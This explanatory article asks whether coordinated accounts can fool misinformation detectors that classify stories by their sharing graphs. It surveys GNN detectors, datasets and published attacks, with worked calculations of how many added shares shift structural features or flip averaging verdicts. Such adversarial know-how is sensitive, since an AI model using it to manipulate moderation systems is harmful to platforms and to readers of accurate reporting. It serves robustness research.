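# Can coordinated accounts fool misinformation detectors that read how a story spreads?

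## How a detector judges a story by the way it spreads

A misinformation detector is a program that labels a news story, or a post about one, as probably true or probably false. Researchers build them because human fact-checking takes a lot of labour. Most detectors examine the story's wording, its claims and the outlet that published it. Others use a record of which accounts on a social network shared the story, in what order and from whom. Such a record has much the same form in every language, whereas a text classifier built for English is of little use in Tamil. A skilled writer can also make a false article look like a true one, but Monti, Frasca and colleagues (2019) argued in *Fake News Detection on Social Media using Geometric Deep Learning* that a record of shares would be hard to tamper with, since individual users generally cannot control how news spreads.

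Coordinated accounts put that last point in doubt. These are accounts, run by software, people, or both, that act together to an unusual degree. Their shares enter the same record as everyone else's. Whether a share can change a verdict depends on what the detector computes from the record, which varies a good deal between detectors.

### One story in four forms

Most of the research uses data from Twitter, now X, where users retweet a post to pass it on to their followers. Suppose Ana posts a link to an article claiming that the town's tap water is poisoned. Ben, Cara and Dev retweet her, and Eve sees Dev's retweet and retweets the post too. The next day, Ben shares the same link in a new post, and Cara retweets him. Ben and Cara also share a second article that week, and Eve shares a third.

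A cascade is an original post together with all the reshares that descend from it. Ana's cascade has five accounts and Ben's has two. A widely shared story usually has many cascades, most of them tiny. The 1,129 web addresses that Monti and colleagues followed produced about 141 cascades each, and the average cascade had fewer than three tweets.

Researchers analyse such a record by turning it into a graph, a set of points (nodes) with links between some of them (edges). They can build the graph in several ways.

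| Form | Nodes | Edges | The example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade | Posts, in order of time | None yet | Ana, Ben, Cara, Dev, Eve; then Ben, Cara |
| Propagation tree | Posts or the accounts behind them | From each post to the reshares that came from it | Ana → Ben, Ana → Cara, Ana → Dev, Dev → Eve |
| Retweet network | Accounts | Between two accounts if one has retweeted the other | Ana–Ben, Ana–Cara, Ana–Dev, Dev–Eve, Ben–Cara |
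| User-post graph | Accounts and stories | From an account to every story it has shared | Water story: all five; second story: Ben, Cara; third story: Eve |

The propagation tree shows the direction in which a story spreads. Its root can be the first post, as it is here, or the story itself. Researchers usually have to estimate an edge such as Dev to Eve, because retweet data do not record it. The retweet network combines cascades, so Ben and Cara, who have no direct link in Ana's tree, are linked in the network because of Ben's later post. The user-post graph leaves out the order of sharing but connects the water story, through Ben, to everything else he has shared.

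### Measuring the shape

A structural feature is a number that depends only on the shape of the spread, not on who the accounts are or what they wrote. Vosoughi, Roy and Aral, in *The spread of true and false news online* (2018), used several that later work has adopted. Size is the number of users in a cascade. Depth is the number of retweet steps from the original post to the farthest reshare, and maximum breadth is the largest number of users at any one depth. Ana's cascade has size 5, depth 2 and maximum breadth 3. A node's degree is its number of edges, which in this tree is 3 for Ana, 2 for Dev and 1 for everyone else.

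Depth can mislead. If a million people retweet a celebrity directly, the result is a broadcast, and yet one stray chain of ten further retweets gives it a depth of eleven. Averaging the depth over all nodes helps with this case but fails where a story creeps along a chain of obscure accounts before a famous one broadcasts it. Goel, Anderson and colleagues (2016), in *The Structural Virality of Online Diffusion*, therefore proposed structural virality, the mean distance between all pairs of nodes in the tree:

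$$\nu(T)=\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}d_{ij}$$

Here *n* is the number of nodes in the tree *T*, and *d<sub>ij</sub>* is the number of steps on the shortest path between nodes *i* and *j*. The sum counts each pair once. In Ana's tree the distances of the ten pairs add up to 18, so the structural virality is 1.8. It would be 1.6 if the other four had all retweeted Ana directly, and 2.0 if the five had passed the post along in a single line. The gap grows with the number of accounts. A pure broadcast stays below 2 however many people it reaches, while a single line of 1,000 accounts scores about 334. Goel and colleagues concede that some trees score high without being viral in any ordinary sense, such as two broadcasts joined by one long path. A more practical limit is that over 99 percent of cascades end within one generation of sharing, so they have little branching to measure.

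An account's clustering coefficient is the fraction of possible pairs of its neighbours that are linked to each other. For a node with *k* neighbours and *e* edges among them, it is 2*e*/(*k*(*k* − 1)), or zero if the node has fewer than two neighbours. The network's coefficient is the average over all nodes. In a propagation tree this average is always zero. Two linked neighbours would form a loop with the node they share, and a tree has no loops because each reshare is attached to exactly one earlier post. Researchers therefore measure clustering on networks among users, such as the retweet network. In the example, Ben's second post completes a triangle between Ana, Ben and Cara. Ben and Cara each score 1, Ana scores one third, Dev and Eve score 0, and the average is 0.47.

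### From measurements to a verdict

The simplest detector of this kind feeds a handful of numbers describing a story's diffusion network to a standard classifier, which learns from labelled examples which combinations go with false stories. *Topology comparison of Twitter diffusion networks effectively reveals misleading information* (2019) describes each network with seven numbers. These include the average clustering coefficient, the size and diameter of the largest connected piece, and the main k-core number, which is the largest *k* for which the network contains a group of accounts that each have at least *k* links within the group. *A multi-layer approach to disinformation detection on Twitter* (2020) splits each network into four layers and computes nine numbers per layer, plus two more, for a total of 38.

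Anyone can check what such numbers mean, which helps when a platform has to defend a decision. But a researcher has to guess in advance which aspects of the shape matter. Monti and colleagues called such hand-made features "rather arbitrary", and Cai and Zafarani (2026) make much the same complaint seven years later in *Spectral Analysis of Fake News Propagation*. They instead propose 35 mathematical bounds derived from the eigenvalues of matrices that encode the tree. Eigenvalues are, roughly, numbers that summarise how the whole tree is connected.

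A graph neural network (GNN) learns its own features from the data. It also uses information that structural features leave out. Each node starts with node features, a list of numbers attached to that account or post, such as a numerical summary of what the account has posted before. The network then repeatedly combines each node's list with those of its neighbours. Wang, Dou and colleagues (2023), in *Attacking Fake News Detectors via Manipulating News Social Engagement*, write the general step as

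$$h_v^{(l)}=\sigma\left(h_v^{(l-1)}\oplus \mathrm{AGG}^{(l)}\left(h_u^{(l-1)},\,(u,v)\in E\right)\right)$$

In this formula, *h<sub>v</sub>*<sup>(*l*)</sup> is the list of numbers that node *v* carries after *l* rounds, and *E* is the set of edges. AGG condenses the lists of all neighbours *u* into one, for instance by averaging them. The operator ⊕ joins that result to *v*'s own previous list, by adding the two or placing them end to end. The function σ is fixed and nonlinear. Without it, several rounds would amount to a single weighted sum. The designs below also multiply the lists by weights that the network learns in training. After the last round, a small classifier converts the story's list into a probability that the story is false.

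Suppose each node has a single value between 0 and 1, which is higher if the node resembles material from past false stories. The water story starts at 0.5, and its five sharers have values of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.7. Their average is 0.8, so the first round raises the story's value. If five more accounts with a value of 0.2 shared it, the average would drop to 0.5 and the first round would no longer raise the story's value, even though the article had not changed. Real detectors use hundreds of values per node and learn how to combine them, so the effect of an added share is much harder to predict.

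Information travels one edge further with each round. After one round on the user-post graph, the water story's list depends on its sharers. After two rounds, it also depends on the other stories those sharers have shared. If Ben now shares the third article, the new edge can change the verdict on the water story.

### Three designs for the user-post graph

The detector classifies a story node in a user-post graph. Wang and colleagues tested three general-purpose networks on this task. The networks differ mainly in how much weight they give each neighbouring node.

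The graph convolutional network (GCN) in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks* (Kipf and Welling, 2016) sets the weights by counting edges. It links every node to itself, so the node keeps part of its own information, and weights node *u*'s contribution to node *v* by 1/√(*d<sub>u</sub>d<sub>v</sub>*), where *d* is a node's number of edges including the new one. The water story, with five sharers, has *d* = 6. An account that has shared nothing else has *d* = 2 and gets a weight of 0.29. An account that has shared 99 stories has *d* = 100 and gets 0.04. Training changes how the network transforms the features but not these weights, so two accounts with the same number of shares get the same weight, whatever they have been posting.

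*Inductive Representation Learning on Large Graphs* (Hamilton, Ying and Leskovec, 2017) introduced GraphSAGE, a method designed for graphs that keep growing. For each node, GraphSAGE randomly samples neighbours, 25 at the first step and 10 at the second in the paper's experiments, and aggregates only those. It then appends the result to the node's own list before applying the learned weights. This keeps the story's own information separate from that of its sharers, so training can determine how much each should count. Because the network learns how to combine neighbours and stores nothing about particular nodes, it can classify a story that first appeared after training.

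In a graph attention network (GAT), the weights themselves come out of training. Veličković, Cucurull and colleagues (2017), in *Graph Attention Networks*, have the network compute a score *e<sub>ij</sub>* for each neighbour *j* of a node *i* from the features of both. It converts the scores into weights that add up to 1 across the neighbourhood:

$$\alpha_{ij}=\frac{\exp(e_{ij})}{\sum_{k\in\mathcal{N}_i}\exp(e_{ik})}$$

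The sum runs over the neighbourhood of *i*, which includes *i* itself. So two accounts with the same number of shares can count very differently, depending on what each has posted and what the story is about.

Before any attack, the three detectors perform about equally well. On the Politifact stories, Wang and colleagues report accuracies of 87 percent for GCN, 86 for GAT and 80 for GraphSAGE. On the Gossipcop stories the order reverses, with GraphSAGE at 88 percent, GAT at 84 and GCN at 83.

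### Two designs for propagation trees

Detectors that use propagation trees classify a whole tree at once. Later work most often starts from UPFD, short for User Preference-aware Fake Detection. Dou, Shu and colleagues (2021), in *User Preference-aware Fake News Detection*, built it on the idea that people share what fits their existing beliefs, so an account's past posts are evidence about what it is sharing now. The story is the root of the tree and the sharing accounts are the other nodes. UPFD attaches each account to the most recent earlier sharer it follows or, if it follows none, to the sharer with the most followers. A language model turns each account's latest 200 tweets into a list of numbers, and a GNN combines the lists of connected nodes. UPFD then averages all the nodes' lists into one and passes it, with a similar list for the article's text, to a small classifier.

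The best version reached 84.6 percent accuracy on Politifact and 97.2 percent on Gossipcop. Dou and colleagues also tested a version that left the article's text out of the last step. When they deleted every edge from its trees, its accuracy fell from 85.6 to 81.6 percent on Politifact and from 95.5 to 93.9 percent on Gossipcop, so it kept most of its accuracy without the tree structure.

By the time Dou and colleagues collected past tweets, some accounts were gone because Twitter had suspended them or their owners had deleted them. The researchers gave each missing account a history made of random tweets from other accounts that had shared the same story. Platforms suspend accounts for coordinated behaviour, among other reasons, so some coordinated accounts may appear in the data with other users' tweets in place of their own.

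Bi-GCN processes a tree in both directions. In *Rumor Detection on Social Media with Bi-Directional Graph Convolutional Networks*, Bian, Xiao and colleagues (2020) reasoned that rumours spread both through deep chains of resharing and widely within a community, and that an ordinary GCN captures these patterns poorly because it ignores the direction of the edges. They run one GCN from the root downwards, so each post receives information from the post it responded to, and another from the leaves upwards, so each post receives information from its responses. At each layer they add the original post's features to every node, so that its influence does not weaken with distance. They then average each GCN's node outputs and feed both averages to a classifier. In each training pass they delete a random portion of the edges to keep the network from memorising particular trees. The node features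 are word statistics from the posts and replies, whereas UPFD uses the sharers' histories. Bian and colleagues tested the method on data from the Chinese platform Weibo and on two older Twitter collections, Twitter15 and Twitter16.

### The Politifact and Gossipcop data

Much of the evidence on whether such detectors can be fooled comes from two sets of stories in *FakeNewsNet*, a public collection that Shu, Mahudeswaran and colleagues (2018) assembled from fact-checking sites and Twitter. They searched Twitter for each story's headline and gathered the posts that came up, along with their retweets, replies and likes.

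| | Politifact | Gossipcop |
|---|---|---|
| Articles in FakeNewsNet | 432 fake, 624 real | 5,323 fake, 16,817 real |
| Propagation trees in UPFD | 157 fake, 157 real | 2,732 fake, 2,732 real |
| Average nodes per tree | 131 | 58 |
| User-post graph of Wang and colleagues: stories | 581 | 10,333 |
| User-post graph of Wang and colleagues: accounts | 276,277 | 565,660 |
| User-post graph of Wang and colleagues: edges | 1,074,890 | 3,084,931 |

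The Politifact labels come from journalists at PolitiFact, who check political claims. For the Gossipcop labels, Shu and colleagues used GossipCop's ratings of celebrity stories, which ran from 0 to 10, and counted everything below 5 as fake. That covered almost 90 percent of the site's stories and left too few real ones, so they took their real stories from the entertainment outlet E! Online and counted every article there as true. A detector that does well on Gossipcop may therefore have learned, in part, to recognise the audience of one outlet. The collection's counts give some reason to suspect this. About 11 percent of the tweets that posted a fake Gossipcop story drew retweets, against 3 percent of those that posted a real one. The difference for Politifact is smaller and in the opposite direction, with 14 percent for fake stories and 17 percent for real ones.

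Politifact has the more careful labels, but it is small. Dou and colleagues trained on about 63 of its stories (20 percent) and tested on about 220 (70 percent), so one percentage point of accuracy is about two stories. The accuracies of UPFD and the user-post detectors are not directly comparable, because the two groups of researchers drew different stories and accounts from the same source.

Both datasets are old. FakeNewsNet dates from 2018, and nobody can fully rebuild it because many of the accounts no longer exist. *Nothing Stands Alone* (2022) gives this as its reason for reusing the copy that came with UPFD. So newer detectors often use the same few thousand trees, which come from Twitter before its current owner took over and before fluent text generators became widespread.

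### What an attacker may do and know

Researchers who test a detector by attacking it have to state what the attacker may change and when. In evasion, the attacker changes what a trained detector sees, for example by adding shares to a story, so that the detector gives the wrong answer. In poisoning, the attacker changes the data on which the detector trains, so that it learns the wrong rule and keeps making mistakes. Researchers also set an attack budget, which limits how many accounts and added shares the attacker may use. Without a limit, the test would be trivial, because an attacker could always add enough shares to drown out the real ones.

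Wang and colleagues studied evasion, in which the detector is trained on clean data. Their attacker controls three types of coordinated account: bots, run by software; cyborgs, registered by people and partly run by software; and crowd workers, people paid for each campaign. These accounts can share more stories, but the researchers don't let them delete old shares because a platform probably keeps a record of what users remove. The attacker also can't manipulate anyone else's account, a restriction that most earlier attacks on GNNs lacked.

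Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker knows everything about the detector, including the weights it learned in training, and can calculate which change would move the verdict most. A grey-box attacker knows only part of this. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the attacker knows which of the three designs the detector uses but not its weights, so it trains a substitute of the same design and practises on that. It also sees the entire user-post graph, with the features and labels of its nodes. Wang and colleagues defend this as realistic because social media data are public, but it still overstates what outsiders know, since they cannot see exactly which graph a platform has built or how it has labelled the stories in it.

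A black-box attacker does not know how the detector works inside. In *A General Black-box Adversarial Attack on Graph-based Fake News Detectors* (Zhu, Pan and colleagues, 2024), the attacker does not even know what kind of graph the detector uses. A detector could turn the same shares into a user-post graph, a graph that links stories with common sharers, a tree of accounts or a tree of posts, and an edge chosen to mislead one of these detectors may have no effect on another. The attacker therefore adds posts to the underlying record of who shared what, from which every detector builds its graph. The attacker does have access to the existing sharing record, and uses substitute detectors trained on it to decide which accounts to use.

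## The view that diffusion patterns are hard to fake

The case for trusting diffusion patterns starts from the fact that all these attackers can add shares, but none can remove or redirect the shares of ordinary users. Someone who writes a false story can revise it until a text classifier accepts it, and can replace an account that has a bad record, but cannot decide which readers share the story.

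Text generators have strengthened the argument. Cai and Zafarani write that generative models have made it easier to disguise the style of false news, and they describe propagation structure as a source of "complementary and robust signals". "Robust" can mean withstanding changes to the writing style or withstanding extra shares, which is a much stronger property. The 2019 paper *Network-based Fake News Detection* claims only resistance to style changes, which is true almost by definition for a detector that hardly uses the text. Monti and colleagues did claim resistance to extra shares, but as a conjecture. They expected attacks to require manipulations of the social network that are "difficult to implement in practice", and left the testing to future research.

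### A detector built on accounts and their connections

Monti and colleagues tested whether such a detector works when nobody is attacking it. They collected 1,084 claims that Snopes, PolitiFact and BuzzFeed had checked, leaving out ambiguous verdicts such as "mixed". Annotators read the web pages connected with each claim and recorded whether each page repeated or denied the claim, so a page that denied a false claim counted as true. These pages spread through Twitter between May 2013 and January 2018 in 158,951 cascades involving 202,375 users. About 83 percent of the stories were true.

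The detector builds one graph per story. Its nodes are the tweets and retweets that mention the story, and an edge joins two of them if one author follows the other or if the story seems to have passed between them. Each node's features describe the author's profile, activity and number of followers, and the post's time and wording. A GNN with two attention layers combines these features across the edges, and two ordinary layers then classify the story.

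Monti and colleagues measured performance by ROC AUC, the probability that the detector ranks a randomly chosen false story as more suspicious than a randomly chosen true one. Guessing gives 50 percent. The detector reached 92.7 percent when it had all of a story's cascades, and 88.3 percent when it had only one cascade of at least six tweets. With all the cascades, it passed 90 percent after two hours of spreading, and the gains levelled off after about 15 hours. When the researchers trained it on older stories and tested it on newer ones, performance fell only slightly, and only after 180 days.

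These are good results, but they don't show how much the shape of the spread contributes by itself. Monti and colleagues removed groups of features in turn and found that two groups, user profiles and "network and spreading", were enough to reach nearly 90 percent. Account owners write their own profiles, and the second group mixes the cascade's tree with follower counts, reply counts and the device that sent each retweet. Performance also jumped between the first tweet and the first hour of spreading, which the researchers took as a sign that propagation matters. But that hour adds new accounts with new profiles as well as new edges, so the jump could come from either or both.

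### Twitter buys the company

All five researchers worked at Fabula AI, a London start-up that three of them had co-founded to sell this technology. *Twitter buys tech start-up that claims to quickly spot fake news* (Puckett, 2019) quotes the company's homepage, which called the approach "far more resilient to adversarial attacks". Twitter bought Fabula in June 2019. The start-up had not yet released its product generally, according to *Twitter acquires deep learning startup Fabula AI to fight fake news* (SiliconANGLE, 2019). Twitter announced that the team would start with the broad task of improving "the health of the conversation" and later work on spam and abuse.

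How Twitter used the technology after the purchase is hard to establish. In CORDIS's *Fake news detection in social networks using geometric deep learning*, a report on the EU grants behind the company, the team wrote that Twitter was using their technology for problems of "platform health". The report covers the period to February 2020 and doesn't name a system or give any results. Later that year, Twitter's graph-learning team published a research agenda that doesn't name a misinformation detector either, but lists obstacles to deploying GNNs. Researchers had tested many published models only on small graphs, while Twitter's graphs often had hundreds of millions of nodes. The team also acknowledged that carefully crafted connections can degrade a GNN's performance. The purchase shows that Twitter thought the approach was promising, but it provides no evidence about how well a deployed detector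 resisted manipulation.

### Rumours without words, names or times

Rosenfeld, Szanto and Parkes (2020), in *A Kernel of Truth*, tried to isolate the pattern. They compared a wedding invitation, which spreads as a star around the couple because guests rarely forward it, with a secret that each person tells to one confidant, which spreads as a chain. People who share a rumour usually don't know whether it is true, but they react a little differently to true and false material. Rosenfeld and colleagues reasoned that many of these weak reactions might add up to a good prediction, as separate bets do in a prediction market.

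They took the roughly 126,000 cascades that Vosoughi and colleagues had collected and removed all text, identities and times. The main tests used only cascades with at least 600 nodes. They described each tree with the Weisfeiler-Lehman graph kernel, which counts the small patterns in a graph. Each node starts with a tag, such as the number of direct retweets it received. In each round, every node gets a new tag made up of its old tag and a sorted list of its neighbours' tags. Ana's tree from the water story, where Eve retweeted Dev and everyone else retweeted Ana, gives the following.

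| Account | Starting tag | Tag after one round |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 3 | 3, with neighbours 0, 0, 1 |
| Ben | 0 | 0, with neighbour 3 |
| Cara | 0 | 0, with neighbour 3 |
| Dev | 1 | 1, with neighbours 0, 3 |
| Eve | 0 | 0, with neighbour 1 |

Ben, Cara and Eve start out alike, but after one round Eve has a tag of her own because she is attached to Dev. The program replaces each combination with a short code and repeats the step, and as in a GNN, each round reaches one edge further. It then counts how often each tag occurred in each round. Ana's tree has starting counts of 3, 1 and 1 (for the tags 0, 1 and 3), followed by 2, 1, 1 and 1 for the four tags of the next round. Placed end to end, these counts form a list φ(*c*) that describes the cascade *c*. The kernel itself is a similarity score for two cascades:

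$$k(c,c')=\sum_{t}\phi_t(c)\,\phi_t(c')$$

It multiplies the two cascades' counts for every tag *t* and adds up the products, so cascades with many patterns in common score high. Rosenfeld and colleagues gave the lists of counts directly to a classifier. They also tried a second kind of starting tag, the number of accounts a user follows. They grouped these numbers into a few broad ranges so that a tag could not identify anyone.

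They kept all cascades of the same rumour together, in either the training data or the test data, and scored the results by F1. F1 combines the share of the classifier's positive predictions that are correct with the share of actual positives that it finds, and a perfect classifier scores 1. The scores below are for their stronger classifier, which combines many small decision trees.

| Information available | F1 |
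|---|---|
| None | 0.16 |
| Shape of the cascade, through the kernel | 0.27 |
| Number of sharers in each range of accounts followed, no edges | 0.68 |
| The same ranges, combined along the edges for two rounds | 0.77 |

A classifier with 32 ready-made measurements, including size, depth and structural virality, did little or no better than guessing without any information. The kernel found a little signal in the shape alone. Most of its score came from counting the users in each range of accounts followed, which reached 0.68 before the method used any edges. Those counts also reveal the size of the cascade, a possible confounder. And users choose how many accounts they follow, so that number doesn't depend on the crowd the way a cascade's branches do.

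Rosenfeld and colleagues also cut the cascades off early. After one hour, when only 17 percent of the nodes had appeared, the kernel method beat every rival that had the complete cascades. It reached 89 percent of its score on complete cascades after 24 hours and 92 percent after 72 hours. In another test they kept only the nodes near the original post, and most of the gain came from the first two generations of retweets. They saw this as a possible safeguard, because if the accounts near the start belong to an established community, an attacker would have to gain influence deep inside it. The argument fails if the attacker's own accounts make the first post and the first retweets.

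Their main claim about attacks, which they called "community robustness", is that a producer of misinformation would have to influence many honest users. They acknowledged that they could test this only to a limited extent, because no available dataset held both the text and the structure needed for a comparison with text classifiers. Vosoughi and colleagues had also removed from the data tweets that a bot-detection program classified as automated, so the cascades were missing many of the accounts most likely to distort them.

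### What a coordinated network changes

Wang and colleagues were designing an attack, so they had reason to look for weaknesses, but they left propagation trees out of it. They argued that an attacker would need many users to share a story to change the verdict on its tree, and that "simple outlier measurements" would easily catch so many additions. They gave this as a reason for choosing the user-post graph but did not test the argument. Other researchers have since attacked tree-based detectors with some success.

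The case for diffusion patterns has three premises: one user cannot shape a cascade, many accounts are expensive, and large additions are easy to see. The first premise does not apply to coordinated accounts. Monti and colleagues wrote about what is beyond "individual users", but an operator with 500 accounts can do more than an individual user. Rosenfeld and colleagues did foresee "concerted malicious action", but they assumed that it would have to work through honest users. An operator can use the coordinated accounts to share a story instead of persuading honest users to share it. Coordination also weakens the comparison with a prediction market, because 500 accounts under one person's direction add only one person's judgement.

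Cost is a more serious obstacle, and it grows with the audience. Take again a detector that simply averages one value per sharer. A story has *n* ordinary sharers with an average of *a*, the added accounts have a value of *c*, and the verdict changes once the average falls to *b*. The number of added accounts needed is then

$$m=n\,\frac{a-b}{b-c}$$

With the water story's values (*a* = 0.8, *b* = 0.5 and *c* = 0.2), the attacker needs one added account for every ordinary sharer, or 130 for a tree with 130 sharers, which is about the Politifact average. Real detectors are not this simple, but Wang and colleagues also found that widely shared stories were harder to attack in the user-post graph. Against the GCN on Politifact, their success rate was 30 percent for false stories with fewer than 10 shares and 6 percent for those with 100 or more. On Gossipcop it fell from 22 to 2 percent. These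 rates include stories the detector had already misclassified, so the attack may have achieved almost nothing against widely shared stories.

An attacker also has to know what to change. Cai and Zafarani moved retweets within a tree, one at a time, to see what raised a trained classifier's probability of a "fake" verdict. Deeper and more lopsided trees tended to raise it, but some moves that added depth lowered it, as did some that added breadth, so no single measurement reliably predicted the effect. Without access to the detector, an attacker could easily pay for shares that push the verdict the wrong way.

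Coordination reduces the cost of faking a diffusion pattern but doesn't eliminate it. An operator can use the same accounts for many stories, and Wang and colleagues rank bots as cheap and paid crowd workers as expensive, though they give no prices. Small stories need few accounts in any case. Early detection, which both groups of researchers count as a strength, makes faking easier because the added shares have fewer ordinary ones to outweigh. At the average pace in Rosenfeld and colleagues' data, a cascade that will reach 600 nodes has only about 100 after an hour.

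The premise about visibility holds up best against coordinated accounts, since accounts that act together may leave traces that a lone account would not. But a detector has to check for those traces, and neither Monti and colleagues nor Rosenfeld and colleagues included a check for suspicious additions in theirs. Wang and colleagues did not say which measurements would catch such additions. Cascade size alone is a poor guide to manipulation, because most cascades are tiny and a true story that becomes popular is also an outlier.

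## The view that coordinated accounts can change the pattern

An operator can change a detector's verdict by adding shares that move the detector's numbers past its cut-off, without controlling how the whole story spreads. Coordinated accounts have long produced cascades. *Detecting and Tracking the Spread of Astroturf Memes in Microblog Streams* (2010) describes about ten bots that posted thousands of tweets against a candidate for the US Senate and coordinated to generate retweets. The effect of such added shares depends on how the detector uses them, and simple arithmetic can show much of this effect before anyone runs an attack.

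### Adding accounts to a cascade

Most news diffusion follows a broadcast pattern, according to *Topology comparison of Twitter diffusion networks effectively reveals misleading information*. A simple version is a post with 100 direct reshares. Its tree has 101 nodes, which make 5,050 pairs. The post is one step from each of the 100 reshares, and the 4,950 pairs of reshares are each two steps apart, so the distances total 100 + 9,900 = 10,000 steps. Structural virality is the mean distance between pairs, which here is 10,000/5,050, or 1.98.

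Now twenty coordinated accounts join in. If they all reshare the post directly, the distances add up to 14,400 over 7,260 pairs, and the result is still 1.98. Suppose instead that the first of them reshares from one of the 100 resharers, the second from the first, and so on down a chain. The *k*-th account in the chain is *k* steps from the resharer at its top, *k* + 1 from the post and *k* + 2 from each of the other 99 resharers, or 101*k* + 199 steps in all. Over the twenty accounts that comes to 25,190. The distances within the chain add another 1,330, so

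$$\nu=\frac{10{,}000+25{,}190+1{,}330}{7{,}260}=5.03$$

| Feature | Original cascade | Twenty more direct reshares | Chain of twenty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 101 | 121 | 121 |
| Depth | 1 | 1 | 21 |
| Mean depth | 0.99 | 0.99 | 2.73 |
| Structural virality | 1.98 | 1.98 | 5.03 |
| Maximum breadth | 100 | 120 | 100 |
| Largest degree | 100 | 120 | 100 |
| Mean degree | 1.98 | 1.98 | 1.98 |

Depth is the easiest of these measures to change. The chain raises it to 21 whether the post had 100 direct reshares or 1,000. Structural virality is the average distance between all pairs of nodes, so the chain affects it less when the audience is larger. With 1,000 direct reshares, the chain raises it only to 2.40. Maximum breadth and the largest degree depend on the size of the main broadcast, which twenty accounts can increase by at most a fifth. Mean degree hardly changes, because in any tree with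 *n* nodes it equals 2(*n* − 1)/*n*, which is close to 2 when *n* is large.

A structural virality of 5.03 would not look strange by itself. Goel and colleagues found a median of about 3 for news cascades of 100 accounts, but values ranged from 2 to 34 in their sample of cascades with 100 to 1,000 accounts.

Lowering the numbers is much harder. Added shares cannot reduce a cascade's size, depth or maximum breadth, and they can reduce an average only by diluting it. Once the chain is in place, it would take another 282 direct reshares to bring structural virality below 3, and the depth would still be 21. Vosoughi and colleagues reported that false stories spread deeper than true ones. If a classifier had learned this rule, a few accounts could make a true story look false more easily than they could make a deep false story look true. The tactic would therefore be more useful for discrediting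 accurate reporting than for protecting a hoax.

The chain may not show up in the data at all, however, because the raw record usually credits every reshare to the original poster and researchers have to estimate the rest of the tree. To find out how much the shape depends on that estimate, DeVerna, Pierri and colleagues (2024), in *How the cascade inference problem distorts information diffusion*, wrote an adjustable rule. It picks the source of reshare *i* at random from the earlier sharers, choosing sharer *j* with probability

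$$p_{ij}=\gamma\,p^{F}_{ij}+(1-\gamma)\,p^{T}_{ij}$$

Here *p<sup>F</sup>* is *j*'s share of all the earlier sharers' followers, *p<sup>T</sup>* is higher the more recently *j* shared the post, and γ sets the balance between the two. When DeVerna and colleagues rebuilt more than 40,000 Twitter cascades, a lower γ produced deeper trees with higher structural virality. They made pairwise comparisons of nine settings of the rule and the method Vosoughi and colleagues had used, measuring depth, breadth and structural virality, and found significant differences in 122 of the 135 comparisons.

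If the twenty coordinated accounts have almost no followers compared with the ordinary sharers, a γ of 0.75 would attach about 15 or more of them to ordinary accounts and break up the chain. A γ of 0.25 would attach about five or more. So an attacker who does not know the reconstruction rule cannot know what shape the added shares will take. The rule is still a weak safeguard, because an attacker can partly control follower counts and the timing of shares.

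Coordinated accounts can change the pattern in another way if the classifier uses retweet networks. The twenty accounts could each post the story separately and all retweet one another, which would take at least 210 shares. The average clustering coefficient would then rise from 0 to 0.17 and the main k-core number from 1 to 19, while the size and diameter of the largest connected piece would stay the same. But such a dense cluster is conspicuous, and the 2010 astroturf study used similar measurements, such as mean degree and the size of connected pieces, to find orchestrated campaigns.

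### No direct test of shape-only classifiers

These calculations show that the features can change, but not how often a trained classifier would then label a story differently. Nobody seems to have published an attack that adds shares to fool a classifier built only on degree, clustering or depth.

In the closest experiment to such an attack, Cai and Zafarani moved retweets around within a tree and found that no single measurement reliably predicted the classifier's response. They did this to interpret the classifier, and it would be a poor model of an attack. Real operators cannot move other people's retweets, and the experiment kept the number of nodes fixed, which rules out adding retweets, the one thing operators can do. Cai and Zafarani also drew two nine-node trees that have the same size, depth, maximum breadth, largest number of direct reshares and structural virality, but differ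 in one of the eigenvalues they use as features (0.166 against 0.198). Someone who matched a true story on the usual statistics could therefore still fail to match it on others.

### Outweighing the ordinary sharers

An edge in the user-post graph records only that an account shared a story, so a detector that uses this graph does not need to know who reshared from whom. The detector's weak point is the step that combines information about the accounts that shared a story.

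Suppose each sharer has a suspicion score, positive if the account resembles those that spread false stories and negative if it resembles those that spread true ones. The detector averages the scores and calls the story true only if the result is below zero. Ten sharers with a mean of +0.6 have a total of +6.0. Seven added accounts at −0.8 bring the total to +0.4, and an eighth brings it to −0.4, which changes the verdict to true. With a hundred sharers at the same mean, changing the verdict takes 76 added accounts, because 75 only bring the total to zero.

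In both cases the attacker needs to add about three accounts for every four ordinary ones, which fits Wang and colleagues' finding that widely shared stories are harder to flip.

However, popularity protects a story only if the detector averages over its whole audience. The detector in *Interpretable and Effective Reinforcement Learning for Attacking against Graph-based Rumor Detection* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2022) averages each type of link separately, with one average for the accounts that posted a message and another for its comments. If a message has a hundred sharers and three comments, one added comment makes up a quarter of the comment average.

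Summing the scores instead of averaging them gives the same verdict in the example, because a sum and an average always have the same sign. The choice matters once the story's own features also count. If the article's wording contributes +1, no number of these accounts can change the verdict under averaging, because the sharers' average can never fall below −0.8. A sum can keep falling as accounts are added, and nine are enough to flip the verdict on the story with ten sharers. The GCN divides each contribution by the square root of the story's number of links, so the sharers' combined influence still grows with their number, but more slowly than in a sum.

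If an attention network gives each added account four times the weight of an ordinary one, two are enough to flip the detector's verdict on the small story. If it gives each a quarter of the ordinary weight, the attack takes 31. Attention can therefore make the attack easier or harder, and an attacker who cannot see the learned weights has no easy way to tell which.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Structural Vulnerability in Graph Convolutional Networks*, describe the fragility of averaging more generally using the breakdown point, the smallest fraction of bad inputs that can push a result arbitrarily far. For a weighted average over *n* neighbours, the breakdown point is 1/(*n* + 1), so one bad neighbour is enough to do this. For a median it is one half. Geisler, Zügner and Günnemann (2020) had already made the same point about sums and averages in *Reliable Graph Neural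 Networks via Robust Aggregation*.

Averaging is less fragile for accounts than this result suggests, because the result requires a neighbour with an unlimited value, which an operator cannot give an account's posting history. If all ten ordinary sharers have a score of exactly +0.6, it would take ten added accounts to flip a detector that used the median, and eight to flip one that used the average. The median has a large advantage only when a few accounts can have extreme scores. If the added accounts each had a score of −6, two would flip the average, but it would still take ten to flip the median.

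The breakdown point also cannot fully explain why Wang and colleagues found the GCN more sensitive to added edges than the other two networks, although they give it as the reason. GraphSAGE can use a plain average, which has the same breakdown point.

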